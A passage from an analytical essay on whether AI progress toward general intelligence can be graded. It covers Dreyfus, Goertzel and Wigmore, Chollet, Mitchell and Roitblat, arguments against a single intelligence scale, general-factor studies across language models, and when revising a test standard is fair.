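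The first-step fallacy shows only that early success, though it may be progress, does not guarantee later success. Comparing AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everybody knows how tall trees are, but in 1965 nobody knew the limits of AI's methods. Even so, Deep Blue's defenders did not claim that it showed much about how far AI had come. Dennett, on the same broadcast, accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts. But when the interviewer asked whether computers were perhaps 50 per cent of the way, Dennett rejected the question and called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI.

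### Why a half-built mind might fail every test

Dreyfus thought that researchers were on the wrong path, but Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, worried that even researchers on the right path might be unable to demonstrate their progress. Goertzel was developing an AGI system called OpenCog. He and Wigmore had noticed that every proposed test of partial progress, such as the coffee test or answering questions about a story, divided their colleagues. Some thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass it, while others thought a narrow program could pass it with a trick.

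Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation begins with cognitive synergy, their hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose there are ten. A system with all ten has general intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. They then added a stronger assumption, that for any task somebody can build a narrow program that is simpler than the six-component system and does the task better. They thought this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs more internal flexibility than one that works alone, which makes it harder to build.

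The scores below are invented, but they fit the hypothesis.

| System | Chess | Story questions | Coffee test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten components | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Eight components | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Six components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Narrow chess program | 99 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Narrow story program | 0 | 70 | 0 | 23 |

The team with six of the ten components it needs scores 3. The chess programmers have built none of the components and score 33, which is higher than the eight-component system's score. Anyone who used these scores to decide which project to fund would choose the wrong one. Building a different six components first would not help the team, because the assumption covers all 210 ways of choosing six from ten.

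In an email discussion that Goertzel posted under the essay, Russell Wallace replied by suggesting a compound test of many different tasks. This works against a single narrow program. With a hundred tests, the chess program's average would fall to about 1, below the six-component system's 3. But somebody could bundle a hundred narrow programs, one for each test, and by hypothesis the bundle would win on every one. Tasks that its makers had not expected would defeat the bundle, but the six-component system would also do poorly on them, since it can hardly do anything. When another participant, Tim Tyler, proposed using many machine-generated tests, Goertzel raised a different worry, that the weight given to each test would decide which system came out ahead.

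Large language models are the best evidence against the hypothesis. The early ones were clearly incomplete, yet they could attempt almost any question, and later ones improved at many kinds of task together. They also replaced the separate programs that researchers had built for tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. If these models are partly built general intelligences, then such systems can earn partial scores, and the grades do not always favour narrow programs.

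A defender of the hypothesis could reply that language models are only very large bundles of narrow skills. Their uneven performance gives this some support, since models that can do olympiad mathematics but give unstable answers when someone slightly changes a medical question do look more like bundles of skills than partial general intelligences. But nobody programmed these skills one by one, so the defender has to explain where they came from.

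Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much if their intermediate results are unimpressive. That conclusion could excuse poor results, but they denied that they were looking for an excuse, admitted that they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of partial progress. Under their hypothesis, a project heading for success and one heading for failure would look the same until very late, so accepting it means giving up the usual way of telling them apart.

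### Skill that engineers can buy

Richard Loosemore, commenting on the same essay, suggested that anyone whose system passed the coffee test should also have to show how the system learned the skills involved. Goertzel replied that a programmer could fake the learning by building in the finished skill and revealing it in stages. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) went further than Loosemore and defined intelligence as learning.

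Chollet argued that skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a human but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Engineers can instead give a machine the skill through built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, or through training data. He concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

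To show what data alone can achieve, Chollet imagined a program that stores game situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action paired with it. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which somebody can generate unlimited examples, but it would still fail in a situation unlike any it had stored. His real example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

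Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Generalizing is difficult when new situations are unlike anything the system or its developers prepared for. The formal version separates the learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, from the "skill program" it produces by practising a task. The skill program is a frozen copy of the learner's ability at that task, and an examiner tests it on new situations. The learner gets more credit for better performance and harder generalization, and less the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed.

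Suppose two learners with the same built-in knowledge become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

In Chollet's terms, Deep Blue is a skill program, and the learner that produced it was IBM's team. He placed the machine at one extreme of a spectrum, among systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge, and wrote that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone uses to write down a proof. McDermott gave Deep Blue a low grade because it had so little breadth. On Chollet's account its grade is zero, and would stay zero even if engineers programmed it by hand to play checkers and bridge and prepare tax returns, because it would not have acquired any of these skills itself.

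Chollet doesn't object to grades as such, and he held that general intelligence is a matter of degree. He would grade how a system learns, using tasks that its developers did not know in advance, and he built the first ARC-AGI puzzle test to do this.

One reply is that learning efficiently is only part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable. An old doctor who now learns slowly may still reason well about a patient unlike any she has seen, and most people would call that intelligent. Chollet wanted a definition that would be useful for research, and did not claim it was the one true definition. Deep Blue therefore scores zero on his measure, but someone who uses the word "intelligence" more loosely can still agree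 with McDermott.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that a benchmark made of one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

Chollet's argument also has a limit. Skill is poor evidence of general intelligence when people could have produced it by supplying enough examples or rules, but he thought that was impractical for many real tasks. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a model to drive a car by imitation. If a machine did well at a task for which nobody could supply enough examples or rules, its success would be evidence that it generalizes. Chollet showed that a grader needs to know how a machine acquired a skill before giving credit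 for it, but not that skills never count as evidence.

### Continuums and counting

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, listed four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence were Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She agreed with Dreyfus that common sense had always been the obstacle on this supposed continuum. She also quoted a version of the tree comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, with a monkey as the climber.

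Mitchell speaks of a continuum of intelligence, but her examples are all about distance to AGI, not degree of intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, also presents her view in terms of distance, describing the fallacy as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward general AI. She may be right that this is a fallacy even if McDermott was right that Deep Blue had a little intelligence.

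GPT-3 was also a poor choice of example. It was much less narrow than Deep Blue or Watson, and OpenAI developed the same basic method into its later models. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. Four years later, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they took the real people. Researchers still dispute whether this method can lead to AGI, but someone who took Mitchell's advice about GPT-3 would have underestimated the models that followed.

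Mitchell's warning about the names of tests has lasted better. In 1976 McDermott had complained that researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" were fooling themselves. He said they should call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applied his point to benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Machines had outscored people on several of these, and journalists reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities in their names, and machines could score well on many of them by picking up statistical shortcuts. A grader should therefore look at what a test required rather than what it was called.

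Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objected to estimates such as the claim that developers had already achieved 88 per cent of the capabilities AGI needs. He argued that if a system's generality were the number of problems it could solve, a pocket calculator would be extremely general, since it can solve a nearly infinite number of them. His argument rules out any scale that counts individual problems. A scale that counts kinds of problem would credit the calculator with only one, but the scale's designers would have to decide what makes two problems different in kind.

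Roitblat's main argument is that a generally intelligent system would pass a test, but passing does not show that a system is generally intelligent, because it may have passed some other way. Similarly, missing cookies do not show who took them. He illustrates the difference that method makes with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A solver could instead notice that the two missing squares were the same colour, while each domino must cover one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Both methods reach the right answer, but the second also works immediately on a much larger board.

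He is right, but his argument, like the similar objection from Marcus and his co-authors, shows only that success is insufficient evidence. An examiner can learn a good deal about a solver's method from varied tests, though usually not from a single one. If the puzzle's board had a thousand squares to a side, a solver that tries every arrangement would never finish, while one that uses the colours would answer at once.

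Roitblat also thought that people give machines credit for human work. He listed 17 human contributions to a language model's success, from the training data to the prompt, and only one by the machine, the adjustment of its parameters. He compared the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across it. The comparison fits Deep Blue well, since much of the team's work was on chess itself. It fits language models less well, because many items on his list, such as the number of network layers, are choices that engineers make once for all tasks. He added that current models could not solve problems that require a new insight and have no known answer. That claim no longer holds, because AI systems proved major new theorems in 2026.

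Roitblat has a separate reason for doubting percentages. He suggested that progress toward general intelligence may be discontinuous, stalling until somebody makes a necessary discovery, after which only a small step might remain. Grades could then be low even when general intelligence is close, or rise steadily for an approach that will never reach it.

### Which quantity each argument concerns

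These critics are often quoted together, but they do not all deny the same thing.

| Argument | Degree of intelligence | Strength of evidence | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy (Dreyfus) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Early success is no guide to what remains |
| Goertzel and Wigmore | Not addressed | Any single test favours narrow programs | Scores may stay low until the system is nearly complete |
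| Chollet | Real, but a matter of learning efficiency | Skill that engineers could have bought is no evidence | Bought skill brings AGI no closer |
| Mitchell | Denied in the name of the fallacy, but not argued | Test names exaggerate what a high score means | Narrow progress need not lead to AGI |
| Roitblat | The question for machines is whether, not how much | Success does not reveal its cause | Progress may be discontinuous |

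All five critics reject narrow successes as a measure of how far AI is from general intelligence, and the replies to them are weakest on that point. Papert could defend Greenblatt's program as progress only by pointing to how Greenblatt had written it. The critics do less to undermine McDermott's claim that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent. Only Chollet and Roitblat give reasons against it, and Chollet's reasons depend on accepting his definition of intelligence.

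## The case that there is no single scale of intelligence

McDermott gave Deep Blue a little credit and Chollet gave it none, but both assumed that it had a place on a scale of intelligence. Other critics reject the idea of such a scale. A grade of 2 out of 100 makes sense only if intelligence has one dimension on which a grader can rank any two systems. If machines have many separate abilities that do not rise and fall together, there may be no fact about which of two systems is more intelligent, and the grade would mostly reflect how the grader chose to combine the abilities.

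The scores below are hypothetical.

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 73 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 67 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 90 | 92 |

System B ranks above System A when both subjects count equally, and below it when mathematics counts twice. No fact about A or B determines which weighting is right. System C ranks first under every weighting, because it is better at both subjects. Some comparisons therefore remain possible without a single scale, but many pairs of systems have no particular order.

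### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. People who hold this view usually place narrow AI below humans, AGI level with humans, and superintelligence, which exceeds humans in practically everything, at the top.

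The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. So they agree with McDermott that intelligence comes in degrees, but they think it varies along an enormous number of dimensions, with no natural way to divide up the goals and environments or to weigh them against one another. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula could give it a very different number.

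Critics of a single scale also object to using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have some general intelligence, although they cannot spell. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea. The tasks people find important are a small sample of all possible tasks, biased toward human interests.

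Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human thinking and "strange" to the extent that it does not. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman skill in some areas, subhuman skill in others, and surprising errors even where it excels. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this work to argue that the errors are blind spots, comparable to the optical illusions that fool people, whereas critics including Marcus have taken them as a sign that the programs are superficial.

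If intelligence had one dimension, a system that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below any human, but if it has many, the mistake shows only that the system is bad at something. One bizarre failure or one high score is therefore not enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence.

The argument also affects estimates of how far away humanlike AI is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before a superhuman one may be caught off guard. A system could surpass people in many respects and still be bad at counting, so the humanlike stage might never come.

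These arguments give good reason to distrust exact grades, but less reason to distrust rough ones. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and a grader needs only that much agreement to put Deep Blue well below Kasparov. The grader cannot defend the figure of 2, however, or a close ranking such as B over A.

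### Measuring generality, or dropping the goal

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, proposed to stop measuring intelligence and to measure generality directly, as how widely and reliably a system performs. They separated three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** developers should build systems that can do many tasks.
- **Stability:** some fixed set of tasks represents the abilities that matter.
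- **Realism:** high scores reflect a real underlying property, intelligence.

They argued that evaluation needs only generality. In their thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and her robot fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but none exists because the sports make incompatible demands. The third trains for performance across all three and succeeds. The example shows that someone can pursue generality without believing in a common ability, but because it stipulates that the sports conflict, it doesn't show that real tasks have no common ability behind them.

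Their basic definition is an average:

generality of model M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up. Dhar and colleagues noticed that a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They therefore plotted success against difficulty, calculated how widely a system's successes spread along the difficulty axis, and used 1 divided by that spread as a second measure of generality. A system scores well on this measure if it succeeds at tasks up to some difficulty and fails at those above it.

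This second measure cannot serve as a grade by itself, because it can score a weaker system higher than a stronger one. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 10. By their formula, the weaker system scores about 1.2 and the stronger one about 0.11, because the stronger one's successes are more spread out. An evaluator would also have to report how hard the solved tasks were. The average depends on somebody's choice of Q, and choosing how often each task comes up is the same as choosing its weight. Dhar and colleagues have usefully removed the claim about a hidden property, but the problem of weights remains. It is less of a problem when the purpose is specific, as when a hospital bases Q on the work it wants done.

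Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argued that the field should replace AGI with many specific goals because researchers disagree about what generality is. They listed eight meanings of the word, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and its success on data it never saw in training. They argued that a shared term hides this disagreement and that the choice among its meanings depends on social and political values as well as technical ones. They also described a "generality debt", which researchers run up when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They doubted that Chollet's ARC tests would help, since developers now compete for top scores on those too.

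Their argument is about what researchers should aim at, and it largely doesn't depend on how intelligence is structured. AGI could be a poor goal even if there were a perfect scale of intelligence. Without such a scale, a company could still sensibly try to build a machine that does most office jobs.

The choice of weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together. If the system that was best at mathematics were nearly always best at vision too, almost any weighting would rank systems in nearly the same order. People's abilities roughly follow this pattern.

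### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with a correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they move together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between different tests of human ability at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on vocabulary average one standard deviation above the mean on spatial puzzles.

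When every test correlates positively with every other, a statistician can summarize much of the pattern with a single dimension, the general factor. In people it typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. The arithmetic is simple if every pair among p tests has the same correlation r. The largest component, a close relative of the general factor, then accounts for this share of the variation:

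share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

Twelve tests with correlations of 0.5 give a share of 54 per cent. Twelve unrelated tests give 8 per cent.

Because of the general factor, an employer who gives applicants a short puzzle test also learns something about abilities the test doesn't cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that general factors from different sets of human tests correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters. The factor also predicts success at school and at work.

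None of this establishes that the brain contains a single faculty of intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical regularity from the general factor as a cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small processes and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Others think scores correlate because abilities help one another develop. A grader can use the regularity to make predictions without settling this dispute, provided that the next person tested resembles the people in the study.

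### Why one test may not stand for many in a machine

A correlation between abilities in people need not hold for machines. Suppose engineers write a program that only solves the analogy puzzles in IQ tests, such as "hand is to glove as foot is to what". It might score as well as a very bright person, but anyone who inferred from its score that it was good at planning, mathematics or conversation would be wrong, because it can't do any of them.

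Chilson and Schwitzgebel made the same point about language models, which can already beat the human average on IQ tests. They wrote that success on such puzzles at best correlates with a wider ability in one species. The correlation holds among people because they all have human brains and upbringings, but engineers can give a program the skill without the wider ability, as Chollet argued about chess.

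Machines may still have a general factor, but researchers have to test machines to find out. One way is to treat models as if they were people taking a set of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills (2025)*, which takes this approach, calls the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The method can show that scores on different tests are correlated, but not that a model thinks as a person does.

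A general factor appears among people at every level of ability. Ilić and Gignac explain that this is why an earlier paper by Gignac and Szodorai proposed defining AGI as the same statistical pattern in machines, rather than as human-level performance. Under that definition, a group of weak models could have AGI if the models that were better at one task were also better at the others. This is very different from what Brockman and Huang meant by AGI, and it means that even a very strong general factor doesn't show how far models are from human ability.

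### General factors across language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that the abilities of language models were "not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general ability could still underlie them.

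Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, 591 models from a public repository. They expected to find four separate abilities below a general one, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. They found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. They cautiously named the strong factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only acquired achievement.

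Four later analyses also found a dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Krakauer studied how the pattern changed as developers released new models. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), examined the parts of one large benchmark. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used the data behind Epoch's index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

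| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 82% for three factors together; 33% for the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one component |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% of the shared variation for one factor |
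| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half for one component |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Krakauer used only five tests, so the largest component would have accounted for at least 20 per cent of the variation even if the tests had been unrelated. Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to one subtask. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which can make the common pattern look stronger than it is. Even so, most of the single-dimension results exceed the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people.

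Part of the difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac used no spatial puzzles, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. They found that their models' average correlation, 0.73, was still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 psychologists find when people take only verbal tests. Machines also take very long tests without getting tired, so chance has less effect on their scores. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63.

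In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI compared how each benchmark ranked the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If models had a separate ability for each category, the gap should have been much wider. However, Epoch AI warned that sparse data covering many years produces high correlations, because a recent model beats an old one at almost anything.

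### Ability, size or training data

Anything that raises many scores at once will produce a general factor. Later models are usually better than earlier ones, and larger models are usually better than smaller ones. Most models have also learned from much the same internet text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Any of these could produce a strong factor, and it would look the same in the data.

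Krakauer removed the improvement that a model's release date would predict. The largest component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so improvement over time explains part of that component but not most of it. He also argued that the general factor had weakened as developers began to specialize in reasoning, because its share dropped to 64 per cent. That figure is based on four models, which are too few to show a trend.

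Size also explains some of the pattern. A model's size is usually its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, with gains that flattened out among larger models. A linear relationship with size therefore leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in the factor unexplained. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for size.

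Kearns nevertheless argued that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model that adjusted for size. This model had three factors that explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation, instead of one that explained 72 per cent. But it also changed how ability translated into scores, from a straight line to an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100 per cent. When Kearns used the curve without adjusting for size, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. It is therefore hard to tell how many dimensions machine ability really has, since a reasonable technical choice changed the answer from one large factor to two of nearly equal importance.

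Another of Kearns's tests suggests that the common pattern reflects more than size. Kearns hid each of the 19 subtasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the best scores on the hidden one. These predictions were more accurate than predictions from size alone on all 19 subtasks. Size and ability are also compatible explanations, since a larger network may score higher because it is more able.

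The effects of shared training data and deliberate effort are harder to separate from ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on them all.

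Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is a second, weaker dimension in its data. The five models at one end of it, all from Anthropic's Claude family, were good at tasks in which they act on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had apparently concentrated on such computer tasks, and the benefit had not fully spread to mathematics. The dimension was statistically borderline, and Epoch AI did not treat it as strong evidence.

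Burnell and colleagues found another hint in 2023. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). If one underlying ability determined all the scores, a change in training should not raise one factor and lower the other. The sample was small, and instruction-trained models may have differed in other ways, so an experiment that changed only the training would be much better evidence.

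The difference between the two worlds matters most for tasks unlike those in today's benchmarks. In the deep world, progress on the benchmarks brings progress on tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement separately, and general progress stops when the money or the training data runs out. Epoch AI suggested testing models on something unusual and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for it.

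### What a single score can predict

Among similar language models, a model's score on one broad test is a reasonable first guess at its scores on others. If a new model is excellent at science questions, we can expect it to be good at programming too, whether because it has a deep ability or because its developer was thorough. The guess is riskier for a model trained for one purpose, and for tasks unlike those in the studies. The studies looked only at language models, so they don't support the guess for Deep Blue or for the program that solves only analogy puzzles.

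Predictions based on how people's abilities fit together are even less reliable. A mathematician who can solve olympiad problems can certainly count the coffee mugs on a table. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same holds for models that excel at advanced mathematics and science. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

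The Google team tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's score when allowed several attempts and its score for consistency ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

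The fall from about 97 to 86 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Given several attempts, the five best models reached 100 per cent, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. The team also built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Still, most of these failures would seem absurd in a person who could do the mathematics.

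Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. Vision also departed from the main trend in Epoch AI's second dimension, and Ilić and Gignac's tests did not cover spatial ability. A general factor found mostly in text-based tests may therefore be a poor guide to a model's visual ability.

Even within one subject, a single score can mislead. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide (2026)* tested 21 models on reworded questions from several benchmarks. The median model scored 94 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording. But it failed at least one rewording of 18 per cent of the problems it had solved, and solved at least one rewording of 64 per cent of those it had failed. Some models failed at least one rewording of as many as 82 per cent of the problems they had solved.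 A teacher who saw a pupil solve a problem would rarely think to check whether the pupil could still solve it when it was slightly reworded.

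## When changing the standard is fair

An intelligence test that works for people can work poorly for machines, and then somebody has to replace it. The replacement often comes just after a machine has done well on the old test, so it looks like moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for intelligence after a machine has met it. People who accuse AI's critics of this have plenty of examples. Critics dismissed champion chess as mere search once a machine could play it, and the Turing test as mere imitation once language models passed.

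In their Nature Comment, Chen and colleagues complained that sceptics change their hypotheses each time language models succeed at something new. Suppose a sceptic says that the models will never solve unfamiliar mathematics problems. When the models solve some, the sceptic replies that real intelligence means discovering new theorems, and remains just as sceptical. Changing the standard once like this may be reasonable. If the sceptic does it a dozen times, the sceptic's opinion evidently doesn't depend on what the models do, so the models' next failure doesn't support it either.

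Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents the complaint as a thought experiment. A friend of the writer suggested that if somebody took today's AI back to 1995, most people there would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would at first, but after a few months of use they would also notice its absurd mistakes, and some would change their minds for the reasons people give now.

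The standard has also changed less than it seems. The critics who dismissed chess in 1997 and those who dismissed conversation in 2025 were mostly different people, so the difference between their standards doesn't show that either group changed its mind. The demand for breadth also predates Deep Blue's win. In 1970, Minsky described a generally intelligent machine as one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

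A claim that a system is generally intelligent is true or false, and people who learn that their old test for it was a bad one should stop using that test. The word "goalposts" suggests a match in which a late rule change robs a player of a goal, but following the rules of a test doesn't entitle a system's makers to the claim. A revision can be unfair if it leaves the critic's beliefs inconsistent with one another, or if no evidence could ever count against it.

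### What people expected of a chess machine

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter speculated, from the same intuition, that only a generally intelligent program could beat anyone at chess. The intuition was sensible, because every strong chess player known at the time was a person who could also do other things, such as plan a holiday or explain the game to a child.

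Deep Blue showed that fast search and enough chess knowledge were sufficient to beat the world chess champion. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the programmer and writer Steve Newman uses chess as his main example of a bad proxy. People wanted to know whether computers could reason, but that was hard to measure, so they measured chess ability instead. Chess turned out to be much easier for a machine than reasoning in general.

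Newman describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and somebody else writes a program that passes it. People then see how the program works, decide that the test never needed real thinking, and look for another test. His description contains two reasons for withdrawing credit. The first is that the program is no longer mysterious, which is a bad reason because every working program has an explanation, and McDermott pointed out that brains must have one too. The second is that the explanation reveals a way to pass the test without general intelligence. This is a good reason, and it is the one that applies to Deep Blue.

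Hackett proposes a third reason in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. He argues that Newell and his co-authors were wrong to treat the machine as a player separate from its programmers, since a computer playing chess is really a human playing "at a distance in time and space". This explains where Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from, but not how it beat Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done.

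The timing of Hofstadter's revision also counts in its favour. In February 1996, he said that chess did not require thought. He already knew how strong Deep Blue was, but it did not win its match against the champion until 15 months later.

### The arithmetic of a revision

Probability theory can separate a fair revision from an unfair one. Take an observer in the 1970s who gives a new machine a probability of 0.2 of being generally intelligent. The observer thinks a general machine would have a 0.9 chance of becoming chess champion, supposing that its makers let it study the game for as long as it liked, and that a narrow machine would have a chance of only 0.05. (All of these numbers are invented.) Then:

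P(general | wins) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.82

P(general | fails) = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.03

A win would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. If an engineer then explains how a narrow machine can win by searching, and this raises the observer's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A win would then leave the probability unchanged at 0.2.

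| Chance that a narrow machine wins | Likelihood ratio of a win | Probability of generality after a win | Probability of generality after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As the last column shows, when the observer learns that narrow machines can win, failure stops being evidence as well. A machine either wins or fails, so if general and narrow machines are equally likely to win, they are equally likely to fail.

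Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general principle. The probability an observer gives a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first row of the table, the observer expects a win with probability 0.22 and a failure with probability 0.78, and 0.22 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.03 is about 0.2, the starting probability. If one result would lower the probability, the other must raise it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from the priest Friedrich Spee, who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof of a cunning witch.

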